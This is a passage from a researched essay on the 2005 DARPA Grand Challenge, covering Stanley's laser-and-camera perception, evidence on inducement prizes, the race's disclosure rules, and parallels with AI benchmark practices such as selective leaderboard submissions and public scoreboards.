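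3. It divided the ground into a grid. If two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres, it marked an obstacle. If it had readings but found no such pair, it marked the square as drivable, and a square without readings stayed unknown.
4. Ten times a second, a planning program compared possible paths across this map and chose one that avoided obstacles, stayed inside DARPA's corridor and kept near the middle of the road.

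The simplest form of this method was useless for racing. If the software's estimate of the car's tilt is off by half a degree, a point 25 metres away appears about 22 centimetres too high or too low, which is enough to make a flat road appear to have an obstacle. This simple version falsely detected obstacles on 12.6% of the ground that the team knew to be drivable.

The engineers found that false height differences grew with the time between the two readings. Two points from the same scan share the same tilt error, so it largely cancels out. Over a longer interval the error drifts and cancels less. The team therefore modeled the variance of a height difference as rising in proportion to the time between readings, and the software marked an obstacle only when drift was unlikely to explain the difference.

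The team used machine learning to tune that test's settings. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacles. The labels were crude, since much of the ground beside a desert road is also flat. A program then adjusted one setting at a time and kept each change that brought the map closer to the labels. On separate test data, the new test and the tuning together cut the share of drivable ground marked as obstacles from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of roadside ground marked as obstacles barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the improvement did not come simply from marking fewer obstacles everywhere.

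Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead. At 25 mph the car covered that distance in two seconds, which was enough time to react. The team estimated from the 2004 course that Stanley would need to reach 35 mph to finish in time, which would leave only 1.4 seconds. A camera could see much farther, but the appearance of a desert road changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens, so no fixed description of "road" would work all day.

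Stanley's solution was to use its lasers to train its camera system to recognise road. The software picked out a patch of ground, usually 10 to 20 metres ahead, that the laser data showed was drivable. It found the same patch in the camera image and learned its colours. It then labelled areas of similar colour connected to the patch as road too, often as far as 70 metres ahead. As the car moved, the software slowly adjusted its stored colours to changes in the light, and it could add a new colour in less than a second when the car went from pavement to grass.

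The camera was less reliable than the lasers. In tests on flat desert roads, it recognised about 90% of the drivable ground between 10 and 20 metres away, but only 69% beyond 50 metres. On mountain roads, the figures were 88% and 55%. The team therefore never let the camera steer, since a steering mistake could have ended the race. If the camera found no clear road for 40 metres ahead, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, which was slow enough for the lasers to take over. As a result, camera mistakes usually delayed the car only a little.

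Three other parts of the software each calculated a speed, and the car drove at the lowest of them. The planner based its speed on DARPA's speed limits, the sharpness of the turns and any swerve the car was making. A health monitor cut the speed to 10 mph when the satellite signal failed. The third speed depended on the slope and roughness of the ground. Driving twice as fast over a bump roughly doubles the jolt, so after a jolt above the limit, the software set a speed that would have kept that jolt within the limit. It then raised the speed gradually on smoother ground. This didn't soften the first bump, but it protected the car in places with many bumps. Rough or steep ground slowed Stanley on 18.1% of the course, and the camera slowed it on 13.1%.

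### Which parts were new

Thrun and colleagues write that Stanley's software broadly followed common practice in the field. Its method of estimating position came from Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann's 1997 work, and its planner resembled one that Alonzo Kelly and Anthony Stentz had described in 1998. By 1993, Dean Pomerleau had used human driving to train a vehicle. Stanley's measure of roughness came from research on planetary rovers.

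The team contributed mostly by making these pieces work together at speed, with a test for drifting laser errors, a camera system that learned from the lasers during the drive, and a speed rule fitted to a human driver. Thrun and colleagues say that the need for speed drove many of these developments, because it made many older off-road techniques unsuitable. The race's influence is easiest to trace through this need for speed. DARPA set a ten-hour limit, and the team worked out that it needed to reach 35 mph. The lasers' range was too short for that speed, so the team developed the camera system. A research grant to study desert driving might not have imposed such a demanding speed.

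The rest of the gain came from testing. Stanley drove more than 1,200 miles by itself before the Speedway trials, and a separate group within the team ran the tests. The engineers also left out equipment that added risk. Their radar detected large obstacles very well, but its connection to the computer repeatedly failed at the Speedway, so they raced without it. The team needed to make that decision to finish 132 miles, though few researchers could publish a paper about it.

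Many of the ideas were therefore available before the race, and robotics laboratories would probably have combined them eventually. The race affected when they did, and perhaps how reliable the first successful vehicles were.

### What studies of prizes have measured

Economists face the same problem with any inducement prize. *Innovation inducement prizes*, a research review by the economist Heidi Williams, notes that sponsors had paid out all but a handful of about 200 prizes on one list. That is weak evidence that the prizes worked, because someone might have met the goals without them. The Archon X Prize offered $10 million for a fast and cheap way to read human genomes, but several firms were already investing in better methods when the sponsors announced it. Sponsors and investors may choose the same technologies because they look promising.

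The National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) compares the DARPA races with the Ansari X Prize, won in 2004 by the first private team to fly a three-person craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Like the 2005 race, the X Prize had a clear goal and a winner but no comparison group, so a case study of either contest can describe how teams responded but can't measure how much sooner the result came than it would have without the contest.

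Three studies reviewed by Williams do have a comparison. In the largest, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected records of the farm-machinery contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. In these contests, 15,032 inventions competed for prizes and the society made 1,986 awards. Nicholas did similar work on Japan, where organisers had given 1.2 million mostly honorary prizes by 1911. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran an experiment with more than 500 programmers on TopCoder, a website for programming contests.

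| Study | What the researchers compared | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| English farm shows | Patenting in each type of technology as its prizes changed | Doubling the prize money went with 4% more high-quality patents, and one extra medal with 20–21% more |
| Japanese competitions | Patenting with and without prizes | About 30% more patents |
| TopCoder, over ten days | Groups assigned at random to compete for $1,000 or for a non-cash prize | Cash nearly doubled performance, with a larger effect on skilled programmers |

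The TopCoder experiment gives the strongest evidence of causation because eligibility for prize money was random. But it lasted ten days and used one problem from NASA, the US space agency, and its participants already entered such contests. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a prize can start a new line of research.

The English study covers a century of real inventions, but the society might have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing. Brunt and colleagues therefore looked closely at the years from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its contests each year through three groups of machines in a fixed order. The first group was equipment for tillage and drainage, the second was machines for growing and harvesting crops, and the third was machines for preparing crops and animal feed. This schedule did not depend on which field was advancing fastest. The effects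 of prize money and gold medals were even larger in those years, which makes a causal reading much more convincing. However, inventors who knew when their turn would come could have held back finished work until then, which would make the prize years look more productive without any extra inventions.

Prizes can also draw effort away from other useful work. In the 2011 draft, Brunt and colleagues wrote that such shifts could not explain the increase in patents, but in the abstract of the later version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) say that these shifts explain part of it. The question applies to the desert race too, because the semi-finalist teams had more than 1,000 members, some of whom would otherwise have worked on different problems in robotics.

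The English results also cast doubt on how much the prize money mattered in 2005. If the English estimate applied to the desert race, which it may well not, DARPA's doubling of the prize would have increased good inventions by about 4%, far too little to explain the capability gains. In England, medals had a much larger effect than cash awards, which on average covered only about a third of the price of one machine. Medals were valuable as advertising, and publicity may have motivated teams in the desert race in a similar way. DARPA called media coverage an essential part of the programme's impact.

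Other historical work is less favourable to prizes. The economic historian Zorina Khan's *Prestige and Profit* matches several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts with patent records. Inventors of commercially valuable products usually took out patents and ignored the prizes, partly because the society at first refused to reward patented inventions. The agricultural society, by contrast, allowed inventors to seek both.

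Khan's *Inventing Prizes* warns that the famous success stories about prizes may be misleading. One is the British government's 1714 offer of £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of work, but waited until 1773 for partial payment. The 2005 race has become a similar story, and people who propose new contests tend to cite its result without asking what would have happened without the race.

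DARPA's evidence for wider effects on research is mostly anecdotal. The agency reported that applicants to graduate engineering courses were mentioning the race, and that it had received many proposals from people new to the agency. DARPA ranked teams after its site visits, so a researcher could get better evidence by using its selection records to compare the later papers, patents and careers of teams just above and just below the cut-off for the Speedway. That would measure the benefit of being selected, but not the effect of the race on the whole field, because the rejected teams had also spent months preparing for it.

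### Finishing the course and meeting the need

A winning entry can meet a prize's technical requirements without achieving the prize's purpose. Williams cites a $30 million prize that a group of US electricity companies offered in 1992 for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical specifications the next year, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 of the refrigerators by 1997. It sold fewer, which many observers blamed on the high price, and never received the prize. DARPA attached no such condition and paid Stanford the day after the race, before anyone knew whether the military could use the technology.

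The race also differed from Congress's goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles crewless by 2015. The law referred to "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle steered by a soldier from a distance would have counted, but DARPA banned remote control. The law was also about combat vehicles, while DARPA designed the desert course to resemble a supply run.

The military did not meet the goal. The most direct transfer came from the truck maker Oshkosh, which put technology from TerraMax into an army cargo truck and demonstrated it in January 2006. But in March 2014, with the deadline approaching, DARPA's examples of military work were still development projects, including one by Oshkosh for the Marine Corps. *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation* (2019), an article from SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, understates this when it says that the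 goal "may have proven elusive".

Timothy Grayson, a DARPA office director who had been a judge at the original contest, explained to SPIE why adoption was difficult. Even a perfect driverless truck would have to work with several military command systems, each built differently, and soldiers in the convoy would need training to work alongside it. The race tested none of this, and it also left out moving traffic. When one vehicle caught up with another, DARPA stopped the slower one so that the faster could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

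DARPA dealt with the first of those limits in its next race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007. Vehicles had to obey California's traffic rules on a course in Victorville with other moving cars. Six of the 11 starters finished, and Carnegie Mellon's team won $2 million. This task was harder and closer to ordinary driving. The civilian results have been far more impressive than the military ones. SPIE traces links from the races to Waymo and Uber, and in 2019 counted more than 20 companies developing autonomous vehicles. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 and has since expanded to other US cities.

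These links make it likely that the races helped the industry, but it might have developed without them. Mercedes tested a self-driving van on roads in 1986, and other researchers made progress with driving in traffic during the 1990s. Many other factors, including a great deal of private investment, could also have contributed in the 15 years between Stanley's win and Waymo's public service. The races probably made driverless taxis arrive sooner, but nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner.

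Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, drew the same distinction between target and purpose in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They also argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

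In both the race and mathematics, the target is much easier to check than the purpose. DARPA could time Stanley to the second, and a computer can verify a proof line by line. Finding out whether soldiers can use a driverless truck, or whether mathematicians have learned something from a proof, takes years and depends on people who did not enter the contest. The comparison is not exact, because a correct proof settles a question permanently and other mathematicians can use the result even if they don't follow the argument, whereas the army gained nothing directly from one car reaching the finish line.

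## What teams and organisers had to disclose

The argument for a common test promises more openness as well as faster progress. Openness covers several things, and a contest can secure some of them without the others:

- Results: how well each entry performed.
- Methods: how the entry works.
- Artefacts: the code, data and designs that other people could inspect or reuse.
- Failures: what went wrong and why, including in attempts that nobody outside the team saw.

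The 2005 race made public the results for every starter and an outline of every team's methods. Teams kept their code and data private, and the public learned how far each failed vehicle had gone but seldom why it had stopped.

### The technical paper

DARPA required each team to write a paper on its vehicle's architecture, sensors, processing and testing plan. The agency published the papers so that teams and other roboticists could exchange ideas, and by March 2006 the full set was on the race website.

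The terms are clearest in DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for the 2004 race. DARPA promised to keep teams' papers confidential until the race ended and then release them. A team could put proprietary details in an attachment, which DARPA would not publish. The agency claimed no intellectual property, so trade secrets, copyrights, patents and software rights stayed with the team or their original owner. Team Overbot (2003) put restrictions on its own paper that expired on 13 March 2004, the day of the race.

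Teams evidently kept their technology in 2005 as well, since several planned to sell it. One company, HD Systems, intended to market a smaller version of the stabilised sensor mount on Carnegie Mellon's vehicle.

In 2004 DARPA also used the papers to control entry. A panel checked each design against the rules and could reject a paper as incomplete or technically weak. Teams had to report later changes at least 14 days before the qualifying inspection, and DARPA would disqualify a vehicle that differed substantially from its approved description.

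This use of the papers caused resentment. According to The Register (2004), DARPA received so many late entries that it limited the field to around 25 teams that had submitted papers early. Many people thought this favoured well-funded and well-publicised teams over smaller ones. For 2005, DARPA instead selected teams by video, site visit and trial runs, which tested the vehicle more than the team's writing.

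It is unclear whether the 2005 papers helped anyone in the 2005 race, because DARPA's report doesn't give their publication date. If the agency kept to its earlier practice, they appeared too late. The 2004 papers are more likely to have spread useful ideas, since they were due for release 19 months before the 2005 race. A new team could have used them to compare designs that had just failed. Nobody seems to have measured how many teams did so, and Stanford's engineers credited their approach to the 2004 leaders' performance, not to those teams' papers.

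The papers were also fairly general. Stanford called its own "a high-level overview" suitable for the public. It lists the car's sensors and computers and names the main techniques, such as machine learning. The team's 2006 journal article, which DARPA didn't require, is much fuller and includes problems that arose during the race. University researchers publish such work because their careers depend on it, but a company selling AI models mostly lacks that incentive.

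DARPA did not vouch for what teams wrote. In a notice on SciAutonics' *Technical Paper for DARPA Grand Challenge*, from the 2004 race, DARPA warns that it cannot guarantee the paper's accuracy or reliability.

Some teams shared more than they had to. Team Overbot's *Public document archive* offered code and a manual for a camera driver, and promised more technology after the race. Stanford also used a software toolkit from Carnegie Mellon, its main rival.

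### Failures and the organiser's own secrets

DARPA published the distance each of the 23 starters covered, down to the MITRE Meteorites' single mile, but gave average speeds only for the five finishers. No team could withdraw a bad result, or quietly enter a second vehicle and report only the better run. In this respect the race was more open than much of today's AI testing.

The distances the vehicles covered didn't explain why they failed. The technical papers couldn't either, because teams wrote them before the race. *DARPA Technical Paper* (Murray, Burdick and colleagues, 2005) described Team Caltech's vehicle almost six weeks before it stopped eight miles into the race. The organisers could usefully have required each team to write a second, shorter paper afterwards. Even that might not have explained why H1ghlander lost power, because its builders didn't find the cause for 12 years.

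DARPA disclosed what it had spent and the five criteria it used to judge the videos, including the vehicle's suitability and its potential to finish. At the site visits, DARPA staff also assessed each team's management plan, and at the Speedway they looked at whether vehicles stayed on the course, avoided obstacles and finished quickly. But the agency's report doesn't give the weight of any criterion, and it lists the 20 eliminated semi-finalists without scores.

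The missing weights matter because the selection involved judgement. The separate table of Speedway results lists 28 teams that completed at least one run, so DARPA must have turned away five of them. It accepted Kat-5 despite a poor Speedway record. That choice turned out well, but an outsider can't work out how DARPA made it.

Teams also had to keep up with changing rules. Team Overbot's archive lists four versions from late 2002 to April 2003, and the last allowed the chief judge to revise the rules at any time. University teams and hobbyists put up with this, but a company whose sales could depend on its rank would have good reason to demand fixed scoring weights before it entered.

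### What AI developers disclose

When frontier developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests, safeguards and known risks. These cards report some failures in more detail than DARPA required from its teams. However, the developer decides which tests to run and how much to report.

| Kind of disclosure | The 2005 race | Frontier developers |
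|---|---|---|
| Results | Distances for all 23 starters | Scores the company selects, plus those from outside testers |
| Methods | A general paper from every team | Much about safety tests, little about training |
| Artefacts | Optional | Usually paid access to the model; some companies release the model itself |
| Failures | How far each vehicle went, but not why it stopped | Selected examples; seldom the versions the company discarded |

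OpenAI deliberately left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason had influenced the decision.

Test settings can matter as much as the choice of test. In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on the MMLU exams, against 86.4% for GPT-4, but the two scores came from different methods. Gemini produced 32 reasoned answers to each question, and Google's method took the most common one when enough of them agreed. GPT-4 was tested more simply, with five worked examples and one answer. Gemini scored 83.7% under that simpler method, below GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 87.3% under the 32-answer method, still below Gemini. Google's technical report included all four figures.

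A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. The best-known study of this is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues published in April 2025. They examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. The researchers analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and made three main findings:

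- Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the months before it released its Llama 4 models.
- Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with publicly released weights had together received about 30%.
- Training on the site's data helped a great deal. When the researchers raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

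Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose own models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome.

LMArena, the organisation that ran the site, replied that the study contained factual errors. It said that any developer could submit models for testing, and that a company that submitted more models was not treating the others unfairly. It also said that it published a score only for the model a company released, and that choosing the best of several different models was not a statistical trick. It objected that the win-rate test used an AI judge instead of human votes.

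LMArena was partly right. If the 27 versions really differ, choosing the best is ordinary product development, much like Stanford's decision to race without its radar. But part of the winning version's lead will be luck, because it was chosen for having the highest score. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually correct this, but the developer would keep the advantage of having learned from 27 trials what voters like.

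Meta also advertised a high Chatbot Arena rating for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The released version later ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as intended, and it updated the policy that month, before the study came out. DARPA's 2004 rule on vehicles that differed from their papers dealt with the same kind of substitution.

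Testers have since made some forms of tuning harder. For instance, private questions or held-out answers now account for most of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index. That limits what a developer can practise on, but it doesn't show how many versions the developer tried before choosing one to release. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. An organiser could also publish how many versions each developer submitted.

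### How public scores affect effort

Leaderboards disclose results while entrants are still working, which may change how hard they work. A trailing entrant may work harder or give up, and a leader may relax.

The economists Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied these effects in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, using records from 57 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts data prediction contests. The contests averaged 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. Kaggle scores each submission on one part of the hidden data and shows that score publicly, then uses another part to pick the winner. The winner was first on the public leaderboard in only 29 of the 57 contests, and in one contest was 54th.

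Every one of these contests had a leaderboard, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it:

1. They assumed that after each submission, an entrant weighs the cost of making another against the improved chance of winning.
2. From the records, they estimated those costs and the range of scores that stronger and weaker entrants tend to get.
3. They simulated each contest twice, once with the leaderboard and once with entrants seeing only their own scores.

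On average, the leaderboard increased submissions by 21% and the top score by 1.7%. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 9 percentage points for submissions and 0.7 for the top score. The increase seems to have come from stronger entrants, who would have stopped at a fairly good score if there had been no leaderboard. In about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowered the top score.

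Lemus and Marshall then ran an experiment that didn't depend on their model. They randomly divided 220 students into 44 contests of five people and gave half of the contests a leaderboard. The students had ten days to solve a simple prediction problem for a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with 8 in those without one. The best scores were also higher in contests with a leaderboard, by about 30% of the average best score across all contests.

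That is a huge effect, but students in the comparison contests got no feedback at all. Some of the extra effort may have come from students seeing their own scores rather than their rankings. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving entrants feedback and weaker evidence for making it public.

A laboratory study separated the two and found the opposite effect. In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) had pairs of students compete over ten rounds. In each round a student could pay $1 for a random score, and the highest score at the end won $10. Students always knew their own best score, and in half of the contests they also saw the highest score so far.

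| Contest | Students in the study | Paid draws per contest, own score only | Paid draws per contest, with leaderboard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, $10 prize | 96 | 8.50 | 7.54 | −11% |
| Four players, $30 prize | 172 | 18.83 | 14.93 | −21% |

The last round of the two-player contest shows why a leaderboard can reduce effort. Scores in this game average 8, but a few are much higher. For a player who cares only about average winnings, a $1 draw is worth buying if it raises the chance of winning $10 by at least ten percentage points. A trailing player should therefore draw only if the leading score is below about 18.4. The leader should stop much earlier, at about 6.4, because many good draws would only extend a winning lead. Without a leaderboard, neither player knows who is ahead, so in theory both should keep drawing until their own best score reaches about 12.2.

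The students behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. Leaders drew less often than followers, and everyone drew less as the top score rose. But with the leaderboard, pairs of students made more draws than the predicted 6.34.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hudja and colleagues show that in a long enough contest the theory's prediction reverses, and the leaderboard increases effort. Ten rounds leave little time to catch up, whereas a typical Kaggle contest lasts almost three months. AI development has no final round, so an annual common test would probably be closer to the long contest, and public scores would be more likely to encourage effort than discourage it.

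The 2004 race may have worked the same way. Its best result was so poor that almost any serious team could think it would do better, and many more teams applied for the next race. A near-perfect first race might have discouraged them.

All of these studies count submissions or draws, which is a problem for applying them to AI because repeated submissions to one test also help developers tune their models to it. A public leaderboard could therefore produce a lot of extra effort, much of it spent on tuning to the test. Kaggle protects well against this by using separate hidden data for the final ranking, and a common test could do the same.

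### When information draws entrants together

Disclosure can also narrow the range of approaches entrants try. If they all learn that one method looks promising, most may adopt it and neglect a less popular one that would have worked better.

*Diversification and Information in Contests* (Lemus and Temnyalov, 2021) models this choice. In the model, only one of several approaches will work, and nobody knows which. Entrants divide their effort between the approaches, and the prize goes to someone who worked on the right one, with a chance of winning proportional to effort. In equilibrium, each approach's share of the total effort equals its probability of being right, so an approach that entrants think has a 70% chance gets 70% of their work.

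The organiser benefits only from effort on the approach that turns out to work, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Suppose that there are two approaches, ten entrants and a prize worth 1. Total effort is then 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, effort *x* on the right approach is worth 1 − e^(−8x) to the organiser, so the most it can gain is 1. If both approaches look equally good at first, the formula gives these values:

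| What the organiser reveals | Split of effort | Organiser's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% / 50% | 0.973 |
| A signal that is right 70% of the time | 70% / 30% | 0.961 |
| A signal that is right 98% of the time | 98% / 2% | 0.982 |

The weak signal is worse than none because it is wrong 30% of the time, and when it is wrong, the approach that works gets too little effort. The strong signal is rarely wrong, so the gain from concentrating effort outweighs the risk of choosing the wrong approach.

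These differences are small, and they depend on how quickly extra effort loses its value. If effort is worth √*x* instead, extra effort loses value more slowly, and the weak signal raises the organiser's expected value from 0.671 to 0.711. Herding is therefore a problem mainly where moderate work on the right approach achieves nearly as much as more work would. In the model, less disclosure is also better when the prize is larger or there are more entrants, which matters when setting the prize.

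The result of a single race, such as the narrow win by Stanford's car Stanley, is weak evidence about which methods work best. A team that dropped hand-planned routes because Stanford had won would have had little basis for the decision.

Sensors are a clearer case of entrants adopting the same design. In 2005 only Team DAD used its new rotating laser scanner. Its builders' company, Velodyne, then sold the scanner to other teams, and five of the six vehicles that finished the 2007 race carried one. This was probably a sensible choice, since the scanner covered every direction, which matters in traffic. The teams converged because the scanner was on sale, not because of a disclosure rule. But the case shows how quickly a field can settle on one design, and a shared leaderboard could make AI models more alike in the same way.

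### What rivals might accept

A common test would need disclosure rules that companies could follow without giving away their methods. Companies would most easily accept rules about results. An organiser could fix the settings, publish every entrant's score and state how many versions each company had submitted, without revealing how any model works. Companies that can afford dozens of private trials might object to losing that advantage, but they would find this hard to defend in public.

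Companies could also accept a rule that the tested model must be the one they sell. The organiser could retest the public version after release and withdraw the score if the two differed substantially. Because companies update their models often, the rule would have to define a substantial change. DARPA's rule did this by treating improved code or sensors on basically the same vehicle as minor changes.

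Disclosure rules are harder to set for methods. DARPA's combination of a general public paper and a confidential attachment is a good starting point, but its time limit on confidentiality worked because the race ended on a known date. A training method can stay valuable until rivals discover it, so no company would agree to publish its best one the day after a test. A general description is about the most an organiser could expect, and its vagueness would at least limit herding towards the same methods.

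Some information is dangerous to publish, whoever owns it. If a test measured how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the organiser could publish a broad rating and keep the questions and answers secret. It could treat techniques for removing a model's safeguards the same way. But a company can also cite danger to protect a commercial secret. The organiser's reviewers could check whether the danger was real by reading the confidential attachment, if the companies trusted them not to leak it.

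Failures would probably be the most useful disclosure for safety and the hardest to obtain. If only one company publishes its failures, its competitors can use them in their advertising. DARPA avoided this problem by publishing all the teams' distances at once, and an organiser could do the same with the tasks that each model failed. If companies would explain the causes only in confidence, the organiser could describe the problems that several models shared without naming the companies. The race doesn't show whether this would work, because DARPA didn't ask teams to explain what had gone wrong.

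Artefacts are the least promising kind of disclosure to require. Some recent AI prizes require winners to release their code, but a frontier developer earns its income by selling access to its model and would lose far more by giving it away than a prize of DARPA's size could repay.

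## Winner-take-all prizes

DARPA paid the whole $2 million to Stanford. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm was less than 12 minutes slower over 132 miles and won no money, nor did the two other vehicles that finished within the ten-hour limit. Several teams spent far more than a chance at the prize could justify, so the all-or-nothing rule alone does not explain the effort they put in.

### Ways to divide the money

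A winner-take-all rule pays only the entrant who comes first. DARPA combined it with a minimum standard, the ten-hour limit, so nobody collected the prize in 2004. An organiser could instead split the money by rank, reward everyone who meets the standard, or publish a ranking and pay nothing. The table applies each rule to the 2005 finishing order.

| Rule | Payments in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | Stanford $2 million |
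| $2 million split 4:2:1 between the top three | Stanford $1.14 million, Carnegie Mellon $0.86 million |
| $2 million shared equally by vehicles inside the limit | Carnegie Mellon $1 million, Stanford and the Gray Team $500,000 each |
| $2 million for every vehicle inside the limit | $8 million in total |
| Ranking only | None |

Equal sharing would have paid Carnegie Mellon twice as much as Stanford because it had entered two vehicles. A fixed sum for every finisher would have avoided that competition for shares, but the organiser can't know the total cost in advance. With a single prize, it knows the most it will have to pay. At $2 million per finisher, DARPA would have owed $46 million if all 23 vehicles had finished in time, and the law reprinted in its report capped its prizes at $10 million a year.

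DARPA paid only the winner in 2005, but it awarded prizes to the top three teams in the 2007 Urban Challenge. Carnegie Mellon's team received $2 million, Stanford's $1 million and Virginia Tech's $500,000. Their vehicles finished within 27 minutes of each other.

The agency also offered 11 teams, chosen from written proposals, up to $1 million each in development money. Seven of those teams reached the final and five finished. One of the four unfunded finalists also finished. The money probably helped, but DARPA would also have tried to fund the stronger teams. Because the task, the funding and the prizes all changed between the two races, comparing them can't isolate the effect of paying three places.

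### How much spending $2 million should attract

Economists often study prizes with a simple model, the Tullock contest, in which an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A team that accounts for a tenth of the total spending wins one time in ten. Suppose that *n* equal entrants compete for a prize *V* and care only about money. One entrant spends *x*, and its rivals together spend *S*. Its expected profit is

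V × x ÷ (x + S) − x.

The equilibrium, where no entrant can gain by changing its own spending, follows in three steps:

1. An extra dollar of spending raises the entrant's expected winnings by V × S ÷ (x + S)². The entrant keeps spending until this gain has fallen to exactly one dollar.
2. Because the entrants are equal, they all spend the same amount. That makes S equal to (n − 1)x and total spending equal to nx, so the condition becomes V(n − 1) ÷ (n²x) = 1.
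3. Rearranging gives x = V(n − 1) ÷ n².

With a $2 million prize and 23 entrants, each entrant spends about $83,000, for a total of $1.91 million. An entrant's average winnings are about $87,000, which leaves an expected profit of less than $4,000. The contest is a good deal for the sponsor, who pays $2 million for almost $2 million of work and benefits from all of it.

Adding entrants hardly changes total spending, which approaches the value of the prize but never exceeds it. Each entrant therefore spends less. In 2005 most teams had to build a vehicle before they knew whether they would qualify, so the 195 applicants may be a better count of entrants than the 23 starters. With 195 equal entrants, each would spend only about $10,000.

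After the failures of 2004, a team might reasonably have thought there was only an even chance that any vehicle would finish in time. That doubt would halve the expected value of the prize and further reduce spending by each of 23 entrants, to about $42,000.

### What teams spent

Published budgets are patchy, but most are far above these predictions.

| Team | Reported budget | Compared with $83,000 | Result |
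|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Team | $650,000 | 7.8 times | Fourth |
| Stanford | $500,000 | 6.0 times | First |
| Indy Robot Racing Team | $400,000 | 4.8 times | Did not qualify |
| Blue Team | $193,000 | 2.3 times | Did not qualify |
| Virginia Tech (two vehicles) | Under $20,000 in cash, about $100,000 in donated equipment | 1.4 times | 44 and 39 miles |

The smaller budgets come from profiles by NOVA, the PBS science series: *Indy Robot Racing Team*, *Blue Team* and *Virginia Tech*. These five teams spent about $1.86 million in total, nearly as much as the model predicts for the whole field of 23, and two of them never reached the desert race.

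The true total was certainly much higher. A member of Insight Racing, which had a very small budget, said in Machine Design's *Blueprint for success* that some other teams were spending millions. Carnegie Mellon may have been one of them, but its PBS profile lists its budget only as "Priceless". PBS called its dozen profiles a "random sampling", yet they include every team that finished, so they may overstate what a typical entrant spent.

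Budgets also leave out unpaid work. According to DARPA, the more than 1,000 members of the semi-finalist teams gave up a significant part of their personal time. If each gave 200 hours, and an hour was worth $25, their time was worth more than $5 million.

The Gray Team's reported budget was larger than Stanford's, although the team has a reputation as the low-budget entry. Cheung, in *Money isn't everything to mastering the Grand Challenge*, described it as a small team with a small budget, competing against better-funded rivals. The two budget figures may not cover the same things, since Stanford had donated help from Volkswagen's laboratory, while the Gray Team had to buy its car and pay a company to fit computer controls. The Gray Team's vehicle did have simpler equipment, with three laser units to Stanford's five. The team was also small and inexperienced, but Virginia Tech was the team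 with very little money.

### Why they spent it

The Gray Team needed about a one in three chance of winning to break even on cash alone, and nobody on the team believed its chances were that good. Paul Trepagnier, its lead software developer, told PBS that he had at first called the project impossible, and that the team would have been happy with 7.4 miles, just beyond the 2004 record.

The project began when one of the company's owners read a magazine article about the race and left it on his brother's desk with the note "Are we crazy enough to do this?" Hurricane Katrina struck about a month before the Speedway trials, and three-quarters of the members lost their homes or could not live in them. The team kept working on generator power, and the company paid for three students' food and lodging, although people trying to maximise their expected winnings would probably have stopped.

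Curiosity and loyalty explain much of this, but there were also material rewards for teams that didn't win:

- **Sponsors.** Carnegie Mellon had more than 40 sponsors, including Boeing, Caterpillar and Intel, and some sponsors' employees worked within the team (Carnegie Mellon University (2005) announced this before the race). A sponsor got publicity and experience with the technology wherever the vehicle finished.
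- **Jobs.** After the 2004 race, which paid nobody, several sponsors offered jobs to members of Carnegie Mellon's team, according to Carnegie Mellon. Anthony Levandowski, who led the Blue Team's attempt with a driverless motorcycle, failed to qualify in 2005 and then went to run robotics work at ENSCO, the company whose vehicle came sixth.
- **Products.** Team DAD's founders wanted to develop their rotating laser scanner further after the race. The scanner took so much time that they tested the vehicle too little, and PBS reports that its mounting failed and cut the power to the navigation system.
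- **Reputation.** The Wall Street Journal covered the Gray Team under the headline "Amateur Team Defeats the Experts". Its members later formed a company, Gray Matter, to pursue more autonomous vehicle projects.

In the model, 23 equal entrants would each spend $500,000 only if the winner stood to gain about $12 million, six times the cash prize. This is only a rough guide to how much the non-cash rewards mattered, because most teams probably spent less than Stanford and none of them was doing this calculation. The model also treats every reward as winner-take-all, but only the cash was. Publicity, jobs and business opportunities went to many teams, including some that never started the race.

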